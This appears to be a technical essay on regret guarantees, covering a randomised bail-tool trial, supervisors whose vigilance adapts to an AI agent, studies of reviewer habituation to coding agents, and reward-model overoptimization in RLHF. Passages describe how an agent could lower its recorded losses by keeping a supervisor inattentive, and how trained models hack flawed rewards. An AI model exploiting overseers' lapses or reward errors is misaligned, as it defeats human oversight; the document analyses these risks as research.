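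Dropping a flag saves 1 and risks the cost of a violent offence multiplied by the largest plausible rise in violent offending. The two are equal at the switch, where a violent offence has a cost of 11, so that rise must be about one in 11, or nine percentage points. This is a worst case that the data couldn't exclude, and the true effect may be close to zero.

They also let the points for each risk factor change. When a violent offence was treated as no worse than a flag, the safe rule ignored past violent convictions. When it was treated as at least five times as bad, the safe rule again matched the existing one. The changes only removed flags.

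A flag does harm only if a judge acts on it. When Ben-Michael and colleagues counted the harm from the judge's decision to impose cash bail rather than from the flag, they found no change to the flagging rule that was safe at any positive level of confidence. The PSA's effect on decisions and behaviour was too small and too uncertain. They had similar trouble improving the formula that combines the two scores. It had never recommended a signature bond for anyone who scored 5 or 6, so the data couldn't show what would happen if it did. They kept the existing formula unless they counted a recommendation of cash bail as at least as harmful as a violent offence.

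The guarantee also holds only on average across defendants, so a change that satisfies it could still harm a group for which the scores are less accurate. Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025), a validation study in South Dakota, found that both scores predicted behaviour better for white people than for Native Americans.

### A trial of the judge with and without the PSA

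These data came from a randomised trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises its final results. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court official deciding on bail saw the PSA and its recommendation in a random half of hearings, and made the decision in all of them.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) can be computed for every case, so the researchers could compare its recommendation with the judge's decision even when the judge had not seen it.

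| | Both chose signature bond | Judge chose bond, PSA cash bail | Judge chose cash bail, PSA bond | Both chose cash bail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 510 | 195 | 89 | 149 | 943 |
| Judge with PSA | 543 | 162 | 70 | 173 | 948 |

Seeing the PSA raised the judge's agreement with it from 69.9% to 75.5%. This increase has a standard error of 2.0 points and a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 9.5 points. The judge imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the PSA, so the PSA changed which defendants received cash bail more than it changed how many did. Following the PSA in every case would have raised the share to about 36%.

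To find out whether the decisions improved, Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. A wrongful release is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or is arrested again. A needless bail is cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. If λ is the harm of a needless bail relative to a wrongful release, the loss is

$$\text{wrongful releases} + \lambda \times \text{needless bails}.$$

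Nobody can count the needless bails, but randomisation lets us estimate how their number differs between the groups. On average, both groups contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Each of these people gets either a bond, which the records then show as a success, or a needless bail. Suppose there are 600 successes per 1,000 hearings without the PSA and 620 with it. The PSA must then have prevented 20 needless bails per 1,000 hearings, although the total remains unknown in both groups. If wrongful releases also fell from 150 to 140, the PSA prevented 30 errors in all.

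In the actual data, the PSA did not significantly improve judges' decisions. The 95% intervals for the change in wrongful releases, needless bails and total errors all included zero, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new arrest or a new violent arrest. The method assumes that the PSA can affect a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This is plausible but not certain, because defence lawyers also saw the PSA and could have told their clients about it.

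The final results look similar. Among people with a score of 5 for new arrests, the share with signature bonds fell from 58% to 45% when the PSA was available, and bail of $500 or less made up for most of the drop. But 28% of the PSA group were arrested again, compared with 27% of the other group. Danser and colleagues also found no significant differences in missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail or racial fairness.

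They conclude that the PSA "simply had no effect", but a non-significant difference can't establish that. With a sample the size of the interim one, the margin of error on the difference in arrest rates is about four percentage points. Their explanation does suggest that any effect was tiny. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. Showing judges the PSA moved a net 56 decisions per 1,000 towards its recommendation. If 5% of the people affected by those decisions could be deterred, the outcome would change for about three people per 1,000. Danser and colleagues also found that people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates, so the PSA may have provided little useful information in this county.

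### The algorithm on its own

The trial included no hearings in which the PSA decided alone, but its data still limit how well the PSA could have done. In the 943 hearings where the judge didn't see the PSA's recommendation, the two made the same choice in 659, so any errors there cancel out when they are compared. In another 195, the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, so the records show what happened under the signature bond. In the remaining 89, the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge chose cash bail, so what would have happened under a signature bond is unknown.

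About 6% of all the people with signature bonds in the trial were arrested for a new violent offence. If the same was true of these 195, following the PSA would have prevented 12 wrongful releases but caused 183 needless bails, a net increase of 171 errors. In the 89 unknown cases, following the PSA would have avoided a needless bail for each person who would have behaved well and caused a wrongful release for each who wouldn't. The total is therefore between 82 and 260 extra errors, or about 9 to 28 per 100 hearings.

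The published analysis replaces the assumed 6% with the recorded outcomes and adds a margin for sampling error. It also includes the hearings in which the judge saw the PSA. In those hearings, the judge less often imposed bail when a bond was recommended, so fewer outcomes are missing and the range is narrower. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have produced substantially more needless bails than the judge did, whether or not the judge saw the PSA. For violent offences, the PSA's overall error rate was also significantly higher than that of the judge alone. The 2025 journal version reports that a large language model deciding in the judge's place would also have done worse than the judge.

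### Which comparator is fair, and what detention counts for

APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a fact sheet for courts, states that the PSA does not replace judicial discretion. A county deciding whether to adopt the PSA should therefore compare the decisions judges make with it to those they make without it. If the county already uses the PSA and wants to revise it, it should compare judges' decisions under the revised and existing versions. The accuracy of the recommendations alone matters less than it seems, since a better recommendation changes nothing if the judge ignores it. The county needs to consider how the PSA would perform without a judge only if somebody proposes to make its recommendations binding. Even then, accuracy is not the only consideration. Imai's slides for a talk on the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), note that people may want to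 hold someone, rather than something, accountable.

The result also depends on which judge serves as the human comparator. The interim data come from a single judge, who was more lenient than the PSA. In a court with harsher judges, the same recommendations could reduce detention. This may partly explain why APPR reports that adopting the PSA can increase release rates without compromising court appearance or public safety. But APPR's fact sheet credits the PSA "in combination with other pretrial improvements", so it doesn't isolate the PSA's effect as the trial does. Judges may also change how much they rely on the tool as they get used to it.

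Whether the PSA alone does worse than the judge depends on λ. Equal weighting makes one needless bail as bad as one violent offence. Many people would find that absurd, while others would reply that defendants are legally innocent and that detention harms them and their communities socially and economically. In the example with 195 and 89 disagreements, the PSA alone is certain to be worse than the judge only if a violent offence counts for less than about eight needless bails. If it counts for ten, the range includes zero, so the data don't show which is worse.

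Counting errors this way also makes cash bail look more effective than it is. A decision to impose cash bail counts as correct whenever the person would have misbehaved on a signature bond, even if they would have done the same on cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which matters a great deal if only 5% of people can be deterred. If those people are spread evenly among defendants, the 250 cash bails per 1,000 hearings prevent about 12 or 13 cases of misconduct, or one for every 20 bails. Someone who would accept eight needless bails to prevent one violent offence might well refuse 20 to prevent one missed court date.

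The safe-learning method adds a value judgment because it resolves every doubt in favour of the existing rule. If that rule is harsh, defendants stay in jail until somebody can show that releasing them is safe, and the rule prevents the court from collecting that evidence. A county that began by releasing the same people could apply the same method and keep releasing them. One remedy would be to randomise the recommendation near the threshold while leaving the decision to the judge. If one in ten people with three to five points got the opposite flag, each of those cases would have a weight of 10, and the county could estimate the effect of moving the threshold without assuming how risk changes from one point total to the next.

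## A supervisor whose behaviour depends on the agent's

A supervisor who works with an agent every day may become more or less attentive in response to what the agent does, as a judge might while getting used to a risk tool. External regret does not capture these changes, because the comparator's score is calculated using the supervisor's reactions to the agent's own behaviour.

### A silent agent with no regret

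Suppose an agent can either flag its doubts about a piece of work or stay silent. A flag makes the supervisor alert for the next round, and silence lets their attention lapse. The loss in each round therefore depends on the agent's previous choice as well as its current one.

| Agent's previous choice | State of the supervisor | Loss from flagging now | Loss from silence now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Alert | 0.2 | 0.1 |
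| Silence | Inattentive | 0.6 | 0.5 |

An agent that is always silent loses 0.5 per round. Its external regret against flagging compares this loss with what it would have lost by flagging to the same inattentive supervisor. That loss is 0.6 per round, so the silent agent has no regret. But an agent that always flags keeps the supervisor alert and loses only 0.2 per round, which is about 3,000 less than the silent agent over 10,000 rounds.

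External regret even ranks the two agents in the wrong order. With an alert supervisor, the flagging agent would have lost 0.1 less per round by staying silent, so its external regret over 10,000 rounds is 1,000. An algorithm with low external regret must therefore learn to stay silent. If its external regret is at most 150, it can flag at most 1,500 times, and its total loss is at least about 4,550, compared with 2,000 for an agent that always flags.

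### The comparator gets its own supervisor

To define policy regret, Arora and colleagues let the loss in round t depend on every action so far, and write it as f_t(a_1, …, a_t). If the comparators are the policies that repeat a single action a, the policy regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a_1, \ldots, a_t)\right] - \min_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a, \ldots, a).$$

External regret instead uses f_t(a_1, …, a_{t−1}, a) in the last sum. This describes an impossible situation, in which the comparator takes different actions from the agent but the supervisor still reacts to the agent's. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that external regret has no natural interpretation when the other party adapts. If the supervisor ignores the agent's history, the two definitions agree.

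Arora and colleagues also describe how an agent could exploit external regret. It could find an action that makes the supervisor respond badly to whatever the agent does, and then repeat that action. This would lower the comparator's reward as much as a trap does.

No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against a supervisor with unlimited memory. For any algorithm that chooses between two actions, the supervisor can set the loss in every later round to 1 if the agent starts with the action the algorithm is more likely to choose first, and to 0 otherwise. The agent's expected loss over 10,000 rounds is then about 5,000 or more, while a policy that always takes the other action loses nothing. The agent's external regret is zero, because both actions have the same loss in any given round.

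Kosoy's trap works the same way, except that a fatal action replaces the supervisor's permanent grudge. The result shows that a guarantee needs some assumption about how long the supervisor's reactions last. It doesn't rule out learning with any particular person.

### Playing in blocks

The assumption that Arora and colleagues use is a bounded memory of m rounds. The loss may depend on the current action and the m actions before it, but on nothing earlier. In the flagging example, m is 1. The agent can then use an ordinary bandit algorithm as follows:

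1. Divide the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds, where τ is greater than m.
2. At the start of a block, draw one action from the algorithm and repeat it until the block ends.
3. Give the algorithm the average loss over the block, as if it came from a single round, and let it update.

After the first m rounds of a block, the supervisor remembers only the current action. From then on, the agent's loss is the same as if it had taken that action from the beginning. The first m rounds may still reflect the previous block, which distorts the comparison by at most m per block. If the algorithm's external regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret is at most

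$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{mT}{\tau} + \tau,$$

where the last term covers an unfinished block at the end. Longer blocks reduce the distortion but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. For a standard bandit algorithm with K actions, R(J) is √(7JK ln K), so the first term grows in proportion to √(Tτ). Setting τ in proportion to T^(1/3) makes the first two terms grow at the same rate, and apart from smaller terms the bound becomes

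$$(m+1)\,(7K\ln K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

In the flagging example with 10,000 rounds, the blocks are about ten rounds long and the bound is about 2,000, which is loose but below the silent agent's 3,000. With a million rounds, the bound per round falls from about 0.2 to about 0.04.

### Why T to the two-thirds is hard to beat

Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) show in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that no algorithm can improve much on this rate. In their setting, the agent incurs an extra loss of 1 whenever it changes its action, and worst-case regret is at least of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. A supervisor who needs time to readjust whenever the agent changes the format of its reports would impose such a loss. This supervisor has a memory of one round, because the loss depends only on the agent's current and previous actions.

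In the proof, one action is always better than the rest by a gap ε of about T^(−1/3). All the losses also drift together by much more than ε. An agent that repeats one action sees the drift but can't tell whether another action would do better. To find out, it has to switch and compare the losses before and after. Each comparison is noisy, so the agent needs about 1/ε² switches, which add T^(2/3) to its loss. If it makes far fewer, it may stay with a worse action and lose εT, which is also T^(2/3). For a million rounds, both figures are about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

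The drift must be correlated between rounds and stay within a limited range. If the noise were independent in each round, the agent could average it out while repeating an action and would need very few switches. An ordinary random walk would carry the losses outside the range from 0 to 1. Dekel and colleagues combine steps on many time scales so that, over a million rounds, the drift in any one round is the sum of at most 20 random steps.

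With full feedback, the agent sees the gap without switching, and the achievable regret falls to order √T, or about 1,000 for a million rounds. Full feedback doesn't help as much with other kinds of memory. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, prove that when losses may drift, an opponent with bounded memory can force regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms, even under full feedback. From full feedback the agent learns how each action would score with the supervisor in their present state, but not how the supervisor would behave after a long run of that action.

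Plain blocks are slightly wasteful when the only effect of history is a switching cost. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026, preprint) presents an algorithm that switches actions at random times within each block and gives extra weight to losses observed close to a switch, when the drift has had little time to change. With two actions and a million rounds, this improves the rate by a factor of about 5.6, ignoring constants.

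### Two ways to state the counterfactual

In his essay on Arbital, Christiano describes a user who, after each action, supplies a function that scores every action the agent might have taken. The action the agent did take may already have influenced the user's judgment. Christiano distinguishes two guarantees. The first treats the scoring functions as fixed and compares the agent with the best policy on those same scores. The second treats as fixed how the scoring function depends on the action, so each policy is judged by the scores its own actions would have led to.

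The guarantee with fixed scores corresponds to external regret. Christiano says that such guarantees are typically easier to obtain. One reason is that the user's function gives the agent full feedback on fixed scores, whereas an agent that allows for the user's reaction sees only the function that followed its own action. The guarantee with reacting scores is closer to policy regret, but it covers only reactions within the same round, so it does not cover the supervisor in the flagging example, who reacts one round later.

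Christiano nevertheless thinks that guarantees with fixed scores are more useful for AI control. He doesn't explain why in the essay, but a likely reason is that an agent judged on the scores it brings about can gain by influencing the person who gives them. Suppose an alert supervisor notices 90% of the losses in the flagging example and an inattentive one notices 10%. The recorded loss is then 0.18 per round for an agent that always flags and 0.05 for one that is always silent. Policy regret calculated from these records favours silence, even though silence does more harm. Policy regret is therefore a sensible way to evaluate an agent when the losses measure real harm, but a risky training objective when the supervisor reports the losses.

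Research on performative prediction deals with models whose deployment changes the data they predict. A forecast of heavy traffic, for example, may send drivers elsewhere. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that its own deployment produces, and performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss once deployed. In the flagging example, constant silence is stable because silence has the lower loss when the supervisor is inattentive, but it is far from optimal. An operator who keeps retraining the silent agent on its latest data won't discover this, because the data never include an alert supervisor.

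*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) models a related problem in detecting money laundering. Freezing a suspicious transfer prevents an immediate loss, but it also removes activity the detector could have learned from. Launderers then watch which transfers get frozen and change their methods.

### How reviewers' vigilance changes

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who reviewed a coding agent's requests to run commands. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the requests. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

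Anthropic used this study to support replacing most human approvals in its product with an automated check. The article doesn't report whether the dangerous command was timed at random. If it wasn't, testers who had already seen 50 requests may have been people who approved requests quickly from the start. The decline could also be due to tiredness rather than the agent's good record.

Real code reviews show a similar trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, with a median of 17 reviews each. Between their earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Better code could explain some of this, and a higher approval rate can also reflect a different style of supervision. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026),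 experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupt the agent more often.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) varied the agent's record directly. Thirty-six people each completed six tasks with a coding agent, in an order that varied between participants. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and contained a defect that the checks missed in two. People caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

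This looks like a very short memory, but the numbers are small. The 95% interval for 1 in 11 extends from almost zero to about 41%. The pattern is odd, because participants caught 39% of the hidden defects that came before any visible failure in the same round. If a failure only made people briefly more alert, detection should have returned to about 39%, not dropped to 9%. Feedback on results may have had a longer effect. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, detection rose from 10 of 36 hidden defects to 18 of 35, although practice may account for part of the increase.

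Other experiments had mixed results. *Bias in the Loop* found that the accuracy of an AI's early suggestions had no meaningful effect on how well people performed, and that their attitudes towards AI were the best predictor of performance. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, an automated system's initial reliability affected people's trust in it, and their trust didn't adjust when its reliability later changed. This suggests that early reliability has a lasting effect on trust, but a person can trust a system and still check it.

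*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5%. Everyone saw the same ten correct suggestions first, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the system's good record contributed to the drop.

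Some supervisor reactions don't require policy regret. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found in a fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. If effort depends only on the current prediction, m is zero and external regret is adequate.

An operator could also try to keep vigilance constant by paying reviewers for it. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises theoretical research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the necessary pay rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. Suppose a careful check takes a dollar's worth of effort, and the reviewer gets a bonus only for catching an error. The bonus must be at least $20 if 5% of outputs contain errors, and $1,000 if 0.1% do. In *Bias in the Loop*, a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference.

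### How short a memory the theorem needs

None of these studies measured m. The hidden-defect experiment suggests m could be as small as one or two tasks, whereas Anthropic's results suggest vigilance may keep changing over 50 requests or more. The bound is very sensitive to this difference. The table gives the approximate number of rounds before the bound on average policy regret falls to 0.1 per round, for an agent with two actions. Arora and colleagues point out that an operator who knows m can choose a better block length.

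| Supervisor's memory, m | Rounds needed if m is unknown | Rounds needed if m is known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 66,000 |
| 10 | 13 million | 660,000 |
| 50 | 1.3 billion | 3.3 million |

A supervisor who reviews 100 requests a day would take about two years to reach 66,000 requests and about 90 years to reach 3.3 million, so with a single supervisor the guarantee is useful in practice only if m is close to 1. A longer memory might be manageable for an automated checker that handles millions of cases, but automated checkers can also be slow to forget. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), AI agents that had seen a partner fail checked it more often, and in most of the models tested, the extra checking had not fully worn off by the end of eleven games.

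Human attention probably fades gradually instead of resetting after exactly m rounds. The proof still works if everything older than m rounds changes the loss by at most 0.01 per round, which adds at most 100 to the bound over 10,000 rounds. Suppose the agent in the flagging example switches from silence to flags, and the supervisor's lapse in attention initially adds 0.4 to the loss, an effect that halves every ten rounds. The effect falls to 0.01 after about 53 rounds, so m is effectively 53.

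To measure m, an operator could switch the agent between flagging and silence at random times, plant one error at a random delay after each switch, and see at what delay the detection rate stops changing. Each person should get only one planted error, because catching it may make them more alert. With detection rates near 10%, the operator would need about 140 people per delay to estimate the rate to within five percentage points. A study the size of Anthropic's could cover seven delays.

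An operator with many supervisors can estimate policy regret without a bandit algorithm. If 100 randomly chosen supervisors work only with a flagging agent and another 100 only with a silent one, each group adapts to its own agent. Once the supervisors' habits have settled, the difference in average harm between the groups estimates the silent agent's policy regret against constant flagging. The bail trial's interim data don't allow this comparison because the trial randomised hearings before a single judge, whose habits could carry over from one hearing to the next.

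## Language models trained on human comparisons

People can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to score either one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, relies on this ability. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward model, which predicts their choices by giving every answer a score. The language model then learns to write answers with high scores. Because raters give only comparisons, regret for a chatbot trained this way is measured using scores inferred from their choices.

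### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers a and b to a prompt x have rewards r(x, a) and r(x, b), it assumes that raters choose a with probability

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}}.$$

The probability that a rater chooses one answer over another depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, which equals the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose raters choose answer A over B in 73% of comparisons and B over C in 88%. The odds are 73 to 27 and 88 to 12, so A's reward is about 1 higher than B's, and B's is about 2 higher than C's. A's reward is therefore about 3 higher than C's, and the model predicts that raters will choose A over C 95% of the time. Adding 10 to all three rewards would change neither these predictions nor regret, because regret is also a difference between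 rewards.

The estimated gap between two answers depends on how often raters disagree about them. Raters who always chose the better answer would reveal the order of A, B and C but not the size of the gaps between them. Those gaps matter when a policy's results vary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) shows this with a choice between a safe action and a gamble. In a version with round numbers, the safe action always earns 1, while the gamble earns 100 once in 100 tries and 0.9 otherwise, or 1.89 on average. A rater who always chooses the higher reward prefers the safe action in 99% of single comparisons. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask raters to compare batches of results by their average quality. With 100 results per batch, the gamble wins about 63% of the time, because that share of batches contains at least one reward of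 100.

The algorithm needs no reward model, and in one version regret grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. But it compares the available actions separately in every state, which is hard to do for a chatbot because conversations rarely repeat.

### An online bound for comparisons

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, prove a regret bound for a learner that receives only comparisons. In each of T rounds, the learner runs two policies, and a rater says which run was better. A run's score is a weighted sum of d features that the learner can measure, with weights that it doesn't know. If s(π) is the expected score of policy π, and π* is the policy with the highest, the regret is

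$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ s(\pi^*) - \frac{s(\pi_t^1) + s(\pi_t^2)}{2} \right].$$

Both runs count toward regret, so a learner that keeps comparing its best policy with a poor one accumulates regret even if it has already identified the better one.

If the learner knows how its actions change the state, then with probability at least 1 − δ its regret is at most of order

$$S H d \, \log(T/\delta) \, \sqrt{T},$$

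where S is the number of states and H the number of steps in a run. Take ten states, ten steps, five features, 95% confidence and scores between −1 and 1. If the unstated constants are 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret until the rater has made about 25 million comparisons. For a language model that writes one word at a time, each partial text is a state. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives more than 100 trillion states after only three words, so the bound shows that learning from comparisons is possible in principle and provides no useful number for a chatbot.

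The proof holds only if the choice model is correct, meaning that raters err as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. If they chose A over C only 80% of the time in the example above, no set of three scores would fit all their choices.

It also requires all raters to share the same weights and never change them. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, so every policy has zero regret by those scores, even though for each answer there is another that most raters prefer.

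Finally, the true reward must belong to the assumed class, which here is the weighted sums of the chosen features. If raters care whether a citation is real but no feature records this, the learner can't learn that preference from more comparisons.

### Answers that the data rarely contain

Because consulting raters throughout training is expensive, many developers collect one set of comparisons in advance. Raters compare answers written by a language model called the reference model. Training on such a fixed dataset is called offline training, and during it developers can't correct a mistaken score by asking raters for more comparisons.

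Coverage then decides what the developer can learn. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure the coverage of a policy π by the coefficient

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}\right],$$

the average, over the answers that π gives, of how many times more often π gives them than the reference model does. The reference model itself has a coefficient of 1, and a high coefficient means poor coverage.

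Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the reward model's average error on the dataset is 0.01. It could be wrong by 0.5 on 2% of the answers, say those that admit ignorance, and right about all the others. A comparator that always admits ignorance gives such answers 50 times as often as they appear in the dataset, so the reward model's average error on the comparator's answers is 0.5.

A reward model can do harm by scoring admissions of ignorance too low or too high. Suppose ordinary answers are worth 0.5. If admissions of ignorance are worth 0.9 but the reward model scores them at 0.4, the trained model avoids them and falls 0.4 short of a comparator that makes them. If they are worth only 0.1 but the reward model scores them at 0.6, the trained model only admits ignorance and falls 0.4 short of a comparator that gives ordinary answers, which the data cover very well. This second failure is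 called overoptimization or reward hacking.

Huang and colleagues relate the two kinds of error. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's answers. The average error on the answers of any policy π is then at most about $\sqrt{C^{\pi}\varepsilon^2}$. In the example, ε² is 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.005, and multiplying by 50 and taking the square root gives exactly 0.5. For a policy π̂ that simply maximises the learned reward,

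$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2} + \sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}\varepsilon^2},$$

where J is the true expected reward and the symbol ≲ leaves out constant factors.

Low training error therefore limits regret if the data cover both the comparator and the trained model. The developer can choose a comparator with good coverage, but the trained model's coverage depends on the optimisation, which favours high scores, including those that are high by mistake. Good coverage is assured if every policy that training could produce has a low coverage coefficient. If no coefficient exceeds 50, a typical error of 0.007 guarantees a regret of at most 0.1, ignoring constants. This condition is hard to meet for long answers, because a model that doubles the probability of each of 20 successive words produces the resulting text about a million times as often as the reference model.

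### A stronger penalty for unfamiliar answers

Developers usually try to keep the trained model π close to the reference model π_ref by subtracting a penalty from each answer's score. The standard penalty is β log(π/π_ref), where β sets its strength. Its average is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. This penalty grows only with the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref, while the coverage coefficient grows with the ratio itself. Huang and colleagues therefore use a penalty proportional to the ratio, based on the chi-squared divergence.

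With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the trained model can give an answer up to about e^10, or 22,000, times as often as the reference model under the KL penalty, while the chi-squared penalty limits this factor to about 11, up to a constant.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses β log(π/π_ref) as an answer's reward. Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, changes one line of DPO by adding π/π_ref to the logarithm, which makes training pessimistic about answers with little evidence in the data.

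They illustrate the effect with four answers and a dataset of 1,000 comparisons. The reference model gives a safe answer half the time, each of two rare answers once in 2,000 times, and a worthless answer otherwise. The safe answer is worth 0.5, one rare answer is worth 1, and the other rare answer is worth nothing. There is a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. If neither does, and the learned reward favours the rare answer worth nothing, DPO's solution with β = 0.05 gives that answer 96% of the time. Its average value is then 0.48 lower than that of always giving the safe answer. χPO's solution gives the safe answer more than 99% of the time, and its average value is only 0.003 lower. A larger β helps DPO, but even the best β leaves a shortfall of about 0.03. No method can reliably match the good rare answer, whose coverage coefficient is 2,000.

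In general, if the policy class Π is rich enough to contain the ideal penalised policy, and β suits the comparator, χPO's regret is at most of order

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where n is the number of comparisons, R the range of the true reward, and V a limit on the range of the rewards that the policies imply. The trained model's coverage no longer appears. With R = 1, V = 2, 100 policies, 95% confidence and constants of 1, a comparator with a coefficient of 2 requires about 330,000 comparisons for a regret of 0.1. A coefficient of 50 raises this to 8.3 million.

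The factor of e^{2R} comes from the Bradley-Terry model. When R is 1, raters choose the best answer over the worst only 73% of the time, so the size of the gap between the two can be estimated from how often raters disagree. When R is 5, they choose the best answer 99.3% of the time, and their choices provide little information about the size of the gap. With R = 5 and V = 10, keeping the shortfall to the same proportion of the range requires about 3 trillion comparisons.

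Huang and colleagues tested both methods by training a model with a billion parameters to summarise posts. They used GPT-4o to judge how often each method's summaries were better than a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
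| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference in the first row, which uses the standard setting, is not significant. χPO mainly reduces the damage from a badly chosen β or too much training. Each figure averages only three runs of a small model, and another language model stood in for human judges.

The guarantee also fails without the Bradley-Terry assumption. If preferences can form cycles, as in the example with three groups of raters, a natural comparator is the policy whose lowest win rate against any other policy is highest. Huang and colleagues prove that data covering this comparator isn't enough, because the learner also needs evidence about the policies that might beat it. In their construction, every algorithm has an error that no amount of data removes.

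Even where the theorem holds, it guarantees nothing about answers that the reference model rarely gives. Off-policy evaluation using the bail records had the same limitation.

### Repairing a reward that someone wrote

Developers of agents for tasks such as traffic control often write a reward function by hand. The result is usually right about most situations and badly wrong about a few. For example, a reward for the average speed of traffic can teach self-driving cars to block a motorway's on-ramp, so that no slower vehicles join. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the hand-written reward and use comparisons to learn a correction. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), repeats four steps:

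1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run it alongside a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers.
3. Ask raters which of two runs is better, one from each policy.
4. Fit a correction to all the comparisons so far, and add it to the original reward.

In step 4, many corrections to the reward would fit the raters' comparisons. If raters prefer the human-like run to the one with the blocked ramp, the method could raise the reward for the first or lower it for the second. PBRR's training loss favours lowering the reward, because hand-written rewards usually go wrong by being too high for some behaviour. The loss also discourages changes to runs that the original reward ranked correctly. Both effects fade over time, in case the original reward was too low instead.

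One version of PBRR has a proven regret bound that grows as √T over T rounds, under assumptions like those of Pacchiano and colleagues. This version compares the trained policy with the reference policy if that comparison is nearly as informative as the best one available. Otherwise, it compares the most informative pair of policies. With ten features, scores between −1 and 1, and constants and logarithmic factors set to 1, the bound is about 6,800 over 10,000 rounds, where the maximum possible regret is 20,000.

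Finding the most informative pair is intractable in complex tasks, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a version that always uses the reference policy. The √T bound does not apply to this version, but they prove that once its policy stops changing, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The theorem assumes noiseless raters who judge each run by how far its decisions fell short of the best possible ones, whereas in the experiments a program generated noisy labels based on each run's total true reward.

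The four test environments simulate pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, motorway traffic and a small tomato garden. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set the reference policy's score to 0 and that of a policy trained on the true reward to 1, so one minus a method's score estimates its shortfall against the second policy, as a share of the gap between the two. PBRR's final score, averaged over three runs, was above 0 in all four environments and matched or beat those of five other methods, including RLHF from scratch. After two corrections, PBRR scored well above the other methods in every environment except traffic, where it matched RLHF. It still performed well when the reference policy was randomly initialised.

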